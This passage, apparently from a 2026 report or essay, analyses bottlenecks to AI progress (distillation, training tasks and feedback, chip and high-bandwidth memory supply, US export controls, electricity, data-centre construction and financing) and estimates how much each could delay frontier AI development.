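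Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, agrees that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning grows. He also doubts the agencies' claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, because the timing is too tight. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so GPT-5 could only have contributed to later versions.

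The agencies' own figures suggest that "core" is an exaggeration. Lambert puts a typical starting set at around a million prompts. At a few thousand tokens per answer, that makes several billion tokens, about the quantity the agencies describe, whereas R1's reinforcement learning involved trillions. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that a starting set can still save a company a lot of time, especially in a field where it has no training pipeline of its own. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts that cutting off access would set some companies back temporarily and hurt small independent ones most. Distillation shortens the delay only for followers, because a company at the frontier has no stronger model to copy.

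### Is data a brake now?

A shortage of good tasks is slowing progress today, though probably not by much, and a shortage of text is not. If more tasks would speed up progress a lot, companies spending many billions on compute would bid their price well above $2,000. Quality control will limit the supply for a while, but agents are getting better at building and testing software, and environments are mostly software. The shortage could plausibly ease gradually over the next year or two.

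The lack of trustworthy feedback on work that can't be checked automatically is a stronger constraint, though how long it will last is very uncertain. It slows AI research less than many other kinds of work, because researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers the loss. It has more effect on choosing research directions and on safety research, where no program can tell whether a model is honest or only appears to be. AI could therefore speed up capabilities work well before it helps much with safety. Progress could also be abrupt if someone finds a reliable way to score judgement, since companies already have the chips, models and years of experimental records to use with it.

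One sign of this would be METR's staff regularly using model-designed tests. Falling sales of expert-written tasks would be harder to interpret, because laboratories are also moving that work in-house.

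## Chips and memory

A developer with good tasks and trustworthy feedback still needs chips for training. Leaders at most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Several steps in making an AI chip each depend on one to three companies, and output can grow only as fast as the slowest step.

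### From design to data centre

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most AI chips but send the designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company, to be manufactured. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chipmaking. TSMC prints each design onto thin discs of silicon called wafers, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that draw features smaller than a virus. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds these machines. TSMC then cuts the wafers into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic.

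A logic die needs very fast memory because it has to fetch a model's weights again for every word. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked ordinary memory dies, and almost all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Advanced packaging joins the memory to the logic. In TSMC's process, called CoWoS, the logic dies and memory stacks sit side by side on a sheet of silicon with very fine wiring, because conventional packaging can't fit enough connections. Manufacturers then assemble the chips into racks for data centres. Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 of them, and the company had trouble building even that many into one unit.

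TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about eight weeks before, so a bigger order takes months to produce more chips even when the factories have spare capacity. When the factories are full, the wait is much longer. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). A new packaging plant then takes three years to reach full output, according to a Hungarian news report, *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026). Memory and logic factories are even larger and also take years.

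### Memory is the scarcest part

Packaging was the scarcest step until early 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how the shortage then moved to memory. TSMC expanded its packaging lines during 2025, while the American designers switched to chips that need far more memory. Nvidia's B300, for example, carries 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 for its H200. By the second half of the year, the four designers were using nearly all the HBM in the world. Their spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and about $20 billion of the increase was spent on HBM.

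The shortage has since become extremely profitable for memory makers. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that SK Hynix took in 104.6 trillion won ($78 billion) in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won, or 80 percent of its sales. Long-term agreements cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company says the shortage could last through 2030, and its chief executive expects 2027 to be the worst year (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). Most buyers will get only 60 to 70 percent of the memory they requested for 2027, according to 3DM's *AI吃掉全部产能！三星、海力士、美光2027年内存已提前卖光* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the trade press.

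SK Hynix's forecast for 2030 deserves some suspicion, because the company benefits when buyers expect a long shortage and sign contracts early. Its customers' behaviour is better evidence. Some have reportedly offered to pay for the company's new production lines, including the ASML machines, and Epoch AI reports that Nvidia is reducing the memory specifications of next year's flagship chip because of cost and limited supply.

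Packaging is also still in short supply, though less so. TSMC's chief executive called the company's packaging capacity "extremely tight" in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*), and in October the company was considering a 20 percent price rise. However, the research firm TrendForce expected the gap between supply and demand to shrink from about 20 percent to 10 percent during 2026 (techsoda, *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*). TSMC has nearly doubled its packaging capacity in each of the last two years. The later figures below come from Chen and from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026).

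| Year | CoWoS wafers a month, by year-end | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 | 2.6 times |
| 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 | 1.9 times |
| 2026 (estimate) | 120,000 to 140,000 | 1.9 times |
| 2027 (planned) | 200,000 | 1.5 times |
| 2028 (planned) | 260,000 | 1.3 times |

Advanced logic has been the easiest of the three to get. The four big AI designers used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS and HBM in 2025 but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic wafers, so they could get more by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. That is becoming harder as AI chips move to newer processes. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's two most advanced processes were both in short supply by September. Epoch expects logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

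### How fast compute is growing

Despite these shortages, compute is growing quickly. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents of AI compute in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will produce another 23 million during the year. New compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

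The compute used to train frontier models has grown faster, at about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5e26 operations. An H100 does about 1e15 operations a second at best, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, a two-month run of Grok 4's size would need about 240,000 H100s, or 1.6 percent of the world's AI compute at the start of 2026. A determined company could therefore keep increasing the size of its largest run for some time even if chip production stopped growing.

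TSMC's expansion plans imply that total compute will grow more slowly later in the decade. With 1.5 times as many packaging wafers in 2027, output can keep growing at the present rate of 2.5-fold a year only if each wafer carries 1.6 times as much compute as the year before. In 2028, each wafer would have to carry 1.9 times as much as in 2027. Performance per chip has improved about 1.6-fold a year, but chips are also getting bigger, so fewer fit on a wafer. Keeping up the present rate through 2028 would take unusually good new chips or a lot of packaging from TSMC's competitors, such as Intel.

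### If new capacity came a year late

Suppose no new memory or packaging capacity opens for 12 months, and expansion then resumes on the old schedule, a year late. Assume that output and total installed compute would both have grown 2.5-fold a year without the delay, and that nobody retires old chips.

Existing factories keep producing during the delay. When the world's total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a year's production at the current rate adds ln 2.5, or 0.92, times the existing total. After a year without new factory capacity, the world therefore has 1.92 times as much compute as before instead of 2.5 times, a shortfall of 23 percent. The shortfall keeps growing afterwards because every later expansion comes a year late.

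Chips might also get better during the delay. The right half of the table assumes that compute per chip still rises 1.6-fold that year and that better chips don't need more memory or packaging.

| Years since the delay began | Shortfall, same chips | Months behind | Shortfall, better chips | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 3.5 | 13% | 2 |
| 2 | 45% | 8 | 27% | 4 |
| 3 | 54% | 10 | 32% | 5 |

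The truth probably lies between the two. New chips have usually needed more memory, but Nvidia's cut to the memory in its flagship chip suggests that designers can use less when they have to.

If the largest training runs shrank by the same share as total compute, a run two years after the delay began would be up to 45 percent smaller than planned. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a 45 percent shortfall is a delay of four and a half months. The effect on capability would be smaller than the effect on compute, because research also depends on labour. Under Tadepalli's formula, researchers would lose about three months of software progress over the three years with better chips, or about six with the same chips, if research compute fell short by the shares in the table and labour didn't change. They would lose more if the AI systems doing the research also ran short of chips.

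A one-year delay in memory would therefore give safety work several more months. That is far more than the two or three days attributed to Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay, and the memory delay would affect every company that buys from the same suppliers.

### Why the shortage eases slowly

Memory makers could build faster, but they have reasons to hold back. A factory they start now will take years to open, and demand may have changed by then. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, warns that today's shortage could lead to overcapacity. In late October, SK Hynix's shares were down by just over half from their mid-year peak despite record profits, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow. The company still plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025. Long contracts and customers' money reduce its risk, so the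 offers to finance new lines matter.

A sudden catch-up is unlikely unless data centres lack the power to run new chips, because buyers otherwise use new capacity as it arrives. Outsiders can also tell in advance when the shortage will end, because memory makers report their spending and contracts every quarter, satellite images show factories, and equipment makers receive orders well before production rises. Governments therefore have at least a year's warning before chips become plentiful, which they don't have for a new training method.

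Falling memory prices, however, would be ambiguous. They could mean that supply had caught up and compute was about to grow faster, or that AI companies had run out of money and compute was about to grow more slowly. HBM shipments and new factory openings would show which was happening.

### Ways around the shortage

Better chips get more computing out of the same factories. Performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, and Nvidia says Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation. But the 2.5-fold annual growth in compute already includes chip improvements, so they would have to speed up to end the shortage.

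Lower-precision arithmetic has been one of the main sources of improvement. Halving the bits used for each number roughly doubles a chip's speed. The common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and going from 32 to 4 gives about an eightfold gain. Epoch thinks most of the easy gains were gone by 2025, since there is little or no room to go lower.

Developers can also get more from the chips they use to serve customers. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute grew only 2.6-fold. Epoch's measure accounts for memory and the connections between chips, which often limit running agents more than arithmetic does. If fewer chips can serve the same customers, a company can use the rest for research.

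A company can also shift chips from serving customers to research. If it uses a quarter of its compute for research, shifting another quarter doubles its research compute, and Tadepalli's formula implies that progress then speeds up by 37 percent. The company can double research compute this way only a couple of times before it runs out of customers' chips, and it gives up revenue that would have paid for more chips. But reallocation takes only days, so it is the main way a chip shortage could, without warning, stop slowing research.

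AI companies can also outbid other industries for chips and memory. They used only an eighth of advanced logic capacity in 2025, so they could increase their share a lot. They have much less room to do this in memory. The chairman of the memory company Adata expects AI to take about 70 percent of DRAM capacity, and taking all the rest would increase that share by less than half.

AI can help design chips, and Google has used it for years to arrange components on its own chips. A better design could save memory or wafer space, and faster design work could bring new chips out sooner. TSMC would still take about four months to make the first batch, and those chips would face the same wait for memory and packaging as everyone else's. Better algorithms could ease this bottleneck more, because they need no new chips.

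### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These restrictions are the clearest case of a government deliberately creating a chip shortage, although they aim to hold back one country rather than AI as a whole.

US chip export rules have changed repeatedly. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* loosened them by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China. Exporters of the H200 must show that sales to China won't reduce supply for American customers (Epoch AI, *AI chip components documentation*).

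On 19 November the bureau tightened the rules on renting. Until then, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced Nvidia chip could often rent time on one in another country. Sellers now need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. A training run the size of Grok 4's would need more than 300 times as many chips.

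Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the next administration never enforced.

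China makes few AI chips of its own. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, its leading designer, will produce 1.5 million in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei's most powerful chip does about half the arithmetic of an H100, which came out in 2022.

Memory is the main limit for Huawei too. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American restrictions took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips this year use Chinese HBM. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China could supply in 2028, an amount Epoch calls implausible, its output would reach about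 11 percent of Nvidia's.

Smuggled chips have made up some of the difference. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025. Its central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI compute in the country. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Epoch's January figures work out to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, which would put SemiAnalysis's total at over two million, above the top of Epoch's range. SemiAnalysis published its figure almost a year later, which may explain some of the gap. On either estimate, a lot of chips get past the export controls, but the controls still matter. Since 2022, about 72 percent of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including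 the chips China makes itself.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

Export controls seem to have held back China's models much less than its chips. Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's, but the AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese AI is only four to eight months behind American AI. Distillation, published research, and smuggled and rented chips help explain the difference. Nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls, and China might have been level or even ahead.

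DeepSeek's failed attempt to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips is the best direct evidence of a delay. DeepSeek couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Chinese hardware has improved since then. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips now run popular models and are starting to train them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, by techbuzzchina, examines that claim.

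The argument for keeping the controls is that China can't replace what they block. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Epoch's estimates are consistent with this, putting Huawei's output at only about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028.

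Opponents of the controls reply that scarcity pushes Chinese companies to use Huawei's chips, find their faults and help fix them. Nvidia's software became good partly because leading AI companies did the same for it. Epoch thinks this could improve Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest, but that the process has only just begun and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can. The controls also have costs for American companies. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule.

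The controls have another drawback for anyone who wants to delay dangerous AI everywhere, because while memory is scarce, HBM that can't go to China goes into American chips. Samsung shipped about seven million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before the restrictions, and American chip designers later took nearly the whole supply. Three million H200s contain 423 million gigabytes of HBM, enough for about 1.5 million B300s, or a quarter of the number of chips Nvidia will make in 2026. Keeping that memory out of China gives the leading companies more compute, so the controls probably speed up the frontier slightly while slowing the followers. The longer American lead makes it safer for American companies to slow down, but the controls don't require them to.

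That advantage should last for several years. The memory gap is shrinking, with Nvidia having 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and a projected 11 times as much in 2028, but Huawei's chips are falling further behind Nvidia's. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Epoch calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

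## Electricity, construction and finance

A developer that gets all the chips it ordered still needs somewhere to run them. Morgan Stanley's analysts warned in 2026 that "there are more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them" (Bryant, 2026, *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*). They expect American data centres to have about a third less electricity through 2028 than the chips sold in that time would need. How much this slows AI progress depends on who goes without power, because serving customers uses a lot of it and a single training run uses little.

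### What a gigawatt site needs

The largest AI data centres now draw about a gigawatt, somewhat more than San Diego uses on average. Building one takes land, permits, a supply of electricity, transformers to lower the voltage for the servers, cooling equipment and many builders.

The developer can connect to the grid or generate its own power. Before a utility connects such a large customer, it has to check whether its lines and power stations can handle the load, and it may have to build more. The wait varies widely between utilities. Bryant lists slow grid connections among the main causes of delay in 2026, along with late permits and shortages of equipment and labour.

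Developers who want their own power station usually choose gas, which puts them in a queue for turbines. *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026) reports a wait of three years or more at Siemens Energy. In the quarter to June, the company shipped 6 gigawatts of turbines and took orders for 15, leaving a backlog of 69 gigawatts. Clearing that backlog would take almost three years at the same rate of shipment, four and a half months longer than at the start of the quarter. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that GE Vernova has a backlog of 116 gigawatts and by July was taking reservations for 2031.

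Gas turbine manufacturers are expanding, and high demand has brought Ansaldo Energia back into the American market (Sonal Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). Transformer supply may take longer to catch up. Siemens Energy plans to make 50 percent more transformers by 2030, only about 10 percent more each year.

GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) puts construction time at just over a year to about 3.6 years. The biggest sites are among the quicker ones, going from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Electricians are so scarce that the best earn $750,000 a year. Servers come last, and Amazon typically buys them only a few months before a site opens. A site with power already secured can open within two years, while one that orders a large turbine today may wait until 2030 or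 2031.

### From gigawatts to chips

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the electricity industry's research institute wrote with Epoch AI, estimates that one of Nvidia's B200 chips needs close to 2,000 watts. The chip itself takes 1,000, and the rest of its server takes about as much again. A gigawatt of computing equipment therefore runs

1,000,000,000 watts ÷ 2,000 watts per chip = 500,000 chips

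One gigawatt can power about 500,000 B200s, not counting cooling. A B200 does 2.27 times as much arithmetic as an H100, so these chips equal about 1.1 million H100s. Cooling adds around 20 percent to the power used at the big technology companies' sites, so a site that draws one gigawatt in total can power about 420,000 B200s.

Real sites come close to this. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has 946 megawatts of computing equipment, and Epoch AI projected it would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. Older sites have much less computing for the same power. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives a figure of roughly 30 gigawatts for the world's 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, or half a million per gigawatt.

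### How much power training might need by 2030

EPRI and Epoch AI forecast that the largest training runs will draw 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, up from about 100 megawatts in early 2025. They calculated the growth in power from three other trends:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

They assumed that training compute would keep growing 4.2-fold a year, and that each year runs would get 10 to 20 percent longer and hardware 33 to 52 percent more efficient. The higher efficiency figure assumes that developers switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. They sampled at random from the uncertainty in each trend and estimated that power demand would grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, with a central estimate of 2.6. At that central rate, demand of 100 megawatts would reach about 12 gigawatts in five years.

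The power a training run needs depends heavily on how long it lasts. Runs had been getting 26 to 50 percent longer each year, which limited their power demand. EPRI expected competition to slow this growth, and its middle case has runs of about 200 days in 2030. But Epoch has since seen signs that runs have settled at around two months. Doing the same computation in 60 days would take 3.3 times the power, or about 40 gigawatts in the central case. Nobody is likely to supply one run with that much in 2030, so shorter runs would probably mean less compute.

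The forecast projects demand for power. Epoch AI acknowledges that it did not model in detail whether that demand could be met, and its 2024 study put the limit for a single campus at 1 to 5 gigawatts. The forecast also assumes that developers will keep wanting so much more compute for each run, and Anthropic's recent models are a reason to doubt that.

The sites now running are well below the 2030 range. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives these estimates, which leave out cooling:

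| Site | Running in November 2026 | Planned | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 946 MW | 1,531 MW | 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | 824 MW | | |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico (OpenAI) | | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Hyperion (Meta) | | 1,632 MW | 2028 |

With cooling, Fairwater Wisconsin would draw about 2.7 gigawatts, two-thirds of the low end of the forecast. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If the next record after New Carlisle is Fairwater Wisconsin in the second quarter of 2028, the doubling time would slow to 16 months, although developers still have time to start and finish other sites by then. If the record keeps doubling every ten months, a single site would reach 4 gigawatts in spring 2028 and 16 gigawatts at the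 end of 2029. Doubling every 16 months would delay those dates to early 2029 and late 2031. The low end of the forecast therefore looks feasible at one site, while the high end would probably take several.

### Ways round a shortage of power

On-site gas is the most common workaround for slow grid connections. xAI ran gas generators at its first Memphis site while it waited for more power from the grid. Amazon and Meta are building large gas plants next to their biggest data centres, according to Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025*. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that developers plan to run the largest proposed campuses entirely off the grid. Not all on-site generation depends on large turbines, since Caterpillar and Bloom Energy, which sell smaller generating equipment, are also accumulating orders.

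Another way is to use the grid when it has power to spare. Utilities build for the few hours of the year when demand peaks, so much of their capacity is idle the rest of the time. A data centre that can cut its use or run on batteries during those hours may get connected without the utility building a new power station. Google has gone furthest with this and already uses batteries to smooth out spikes in demand. Being flexible is easier when a data centre is answering users' questions than when it is training a model, because a company can send a question to a data centre in another region, while stopping part of a training run holds up the rest.

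Developers can also spread one training run over several sites. Each site processes its share of a batch, then exchanges updates with the others before the next batch starts. Google trained its Gemini models this way across more than one metropolitan area, and has reportedly linked clusters 15 to 50 miles apart. Distance is a fairly small problem. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back, and even in Epoch's enormous hypothetical run each batch took about 100 milliseconds. The volume of data is a harder problem. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters produces two terabytes of updates per batch, and sending them in one second requires a link of 16 terabits a second. Spreading out a run helps when no single place has enough power, but it doesn't relieve a national shortage.

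Developers are building data centres outside the United States, but only on a small scale so far. OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates was due to have about 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and two million by January 2028. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Gulf states offering energy and capital to attract developers while grid limits, permits and politics increasingly constrain building in the United States. The United States still had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in May 2025, and all of Europe's major reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle. Other countries would need years to replace American sites.

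The easiest option may be to put better chips in buildings that already have power. By EPRI's figures, a B200 does about 60 percent more computing per watt than an H100. Upgrading costs a lot and uses scarce memory, but it needs no new power station. Elon Musk also wants to put processors in orbit, which nobody does yet at a useful scale.

### Local opposition

Communities have stopped or delayed several large projects. Digital Gateway, a big data-centre development planned by Blackstone-owned QTS in Virginia, had been cancelled by early July 2026. Hsiao (2026), in *AI's bottleneck has shifted from chips to infrastructure*, takes the cancellation as evidence that land, power and community support may now matter as much as chips. In New Mexico, state regulators blocked a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, the Stargate site in the table above. Oracle responded with a force majeure notice to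 limit what it would owe if the project were late. Companies normally use these notices for events like natural disasters. Google has halted work on two sites in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review, and permit delays have left a Microsoft project in Michigan in doubt, according to The Week's *Data centers* (2026).

Bryant also lists construction moratoria (temporary bans on building) as a cause of delay. Opponents have sued to overturn these bans as unconstitutional, according to a Heatmap headline listed in Faster, Please!'s *FP Week in Review 46*. Even a proposed ban could deter a developer, since lenders won't want to finance a site that may never get its permit.

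Half of the large data-centre projects announced for 2026 have not broken ground, and Goldman Sachs estimates that only half of planned capacity may get built in the near term. But plans are a poor measure of what the industry needs, because almost half of the American pipeline belongs to companies that have never built a data centre, and many of those projects might have failed anyway. The big companies are still building, with Amazon alone adding 3.8 gigawatts in a year.

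Local bans and cancellations probably move construction more than they stop it, because the customer, the chips and most of the money can go to another county. Anthropic, for example, has arranged capacity at five sites through several developers, so losing one would not stop the rest. Moving still takes time. Grid connections and permits don't transfer to a new site, and a developer that starts again may lose a year or two. If opposition kept the world's AI compute 10 percent below what it would otherwise be, the delay would be about six weeks, since compute is growing 2.5-fold a year. A national ban in the country that has so much of the world's capacity would cause a far longer delay.

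### Money

The Information cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, a 4-gigawatt training site would cost $200 billion. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025, 84 percent more than in 2024, and Quartz (2026) reports projections of $600 to $700 billion for 2026.

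Those projections imply that spending growth has slowed to 45 to 70 percent a year. Chip performance per dollar also improves by about 32 percent a year, so the four companies could buy roughly 1.9 to 2.2 times as much new compute in 2026 as in 2025. That is less than the 2.5-fold growth of recent years, and high memory prices reduce it further. Other buyers have to make up the difference, mostly with borrowed money. The big companies are also running out of their own cash. In June, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by the four companies and Oracle was on track to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter.

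The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck, in an article promoting a panel of executives from companies that borrow heavily to rent out chips. Epoch AI disagrees in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), using Anthropic as its example. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, and lenders have since provided nearly all of that amount. Most of the money went to separate companies that buy Google's AI chips or build data centres, and that repay the loans from what Anthropic pays to use them. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips sell, promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on the chips if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on the largest part of the chip debt, which is covered by Broadcom's promise and repaid first. They wanted 8.5 percent on the part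 with neither protection.

That is good evidence that a leading AI company could borrow enough in early 2026, but the plans for the next few years are much larger. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone describe the chip loans as the first deal in a programme meant to support more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading developers through 2028. At Huang's $50 billion a gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost $1 trillion.

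Whether AI companies can afford this depends almost entirely on growth. By May 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion in February. At those rates, $1 trillion is about 14 years of the two companies' combined revenue. It would be three and a half years' worth if their revenue doubled each year for two years, and nearly ten if it grew 20 percent a year instead. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, has said that one to two years ahead "the range of outcomes starts to be really, really wide", and that a company which buys too much capacity can go out of business (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026)). The payments are spread over years, and Anthropic can avoid some of them. For instance, it may be able to cancel a $44.6 billion contract with the start-up Nscale if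 Nscale delivers late.

If investors lost confidence, AI compute would keep growing for a while on money that lenders had already promised. If purchases of new chips then fell to half their present rate and stayed there, compute would be seven months behind its previous trend after one year and more than 15 months behind after two, about twice the delay from a year without new memory or packaging capacity. The real delay would be somewhat shorter, because falling chip and memory prices would let the same money buy more. A slump in customer demand would also free chips for research, so capabilities might slow much less than sales did.

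Finance does not seem to limit the leading companies today, but it is the bottleneck here most likely to tighten suddenly, because lenders can change their minds in a week, whereas turbine queues change over years. If lenders did pull back, the buildout would take longer to recover than it took to slow, since memory makers and builders would have cancelled their own expansion in the meantime.

### Does power delay training or customers?

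So far, power shortages have mostly affected customers rather than training. A two-month training run of Grok 4's size would need 240,000 H100s. At EPRI's figure of 1,500 watts each, they would draw around 360 megawatts, little more than 1 percent of the world's AI power capacity. Colossus 2 alone could carry out about 2.3e27 operations in two months, more than four times Grok 4's total and over 20 times what most of Anthropic's 2026 models took to train. A company short of capacity can also protect its training by rationing customers' use. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes monthly subscriptions with usage limits and services that send easy questions to smaller models.

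The leading laboratories can also bid for a lot of AI compute that they don't already use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a ninth of the world total at the start of 2026.

Power shortages could still slow research by limiting experiments, which use about as much power as final training runs. Suppose Morgan Stanley is right and the shortfall applies worldwide, so that only two-thirds of the new compute expected by the end of 2028 is switched on. Total compute would then be 28 percent lower than planned, a delay of about four months. If research compute were cut by the same percentage, Tadepalli's formula implies that software progress would lose about two months over the two years. Companies that put research ahead of customers would lose less, at least until the lost revenue made it harder to pay for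 the next site.

Power may matter more for training later on. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, a run in January 2027 would need about 5.6e27 operations, more than twice what Colossus 2 can do in two months. Developers have not needed runs that large to keep improving their models. If they did need them, they would have to spread each run over several sites or run it for longer. The first signs visible to outsiders might be new fibre links between distant campuses, or chips that companies had bought but couldn't power.

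## Scarce compute when AI does the research

A shortage of chips or power slows AI research mainly by limiting experiments, since a final training run uses so little of the world's compute. Until recently developers were short of both chips and skilled people, but AI systems are now easing the shortage of people, at least for programming. If chips stay scarce while research labour becomes plentiful, compute could become the main limit on progress, unless the new AI researchers learn to need less of it.

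### Why ideas need experiments

Nobody can reliably tell by thinking alone whether a change to a training method will work. Suppose a researcher wants to try a new mix of training data. She writes the code, trains two small models that differ only in their data, and compares their loss. Random variation between runs can hide a small gain, so she may train each model several times. If the new mix gives a lower loss, she repeats the comparison on larger models, because some improvements disappear as models grow. She needs labour to write the code, but almost every step after that requires chips.

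Small experiments can also make a good idea look weaker than it is. Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured efficiency gains may come from a handful of changes that help more at larger scale, so a laboratory that ran only small tests would miss some of the best ideas. Denain and Wu describe how, before the final training run, companies use compute for experiments of many sizes, for generating synthetic data, and for models they never release.

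Labour can replace some of this compute. A careful programmer catches a bug that would have wasted a week of chip time, and a researcher with good judgement stops a hopeless run early or answers the same question with a smaller test. Some useful work, such as building better tools around a finished model, needs almost no experiments. The dispute is over how much compute labour can save.

### Greenblatt's formula

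Ryan Greenblatt's formula, which Tadepalli used to study Anthropic, is one answer:

speed of research = (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

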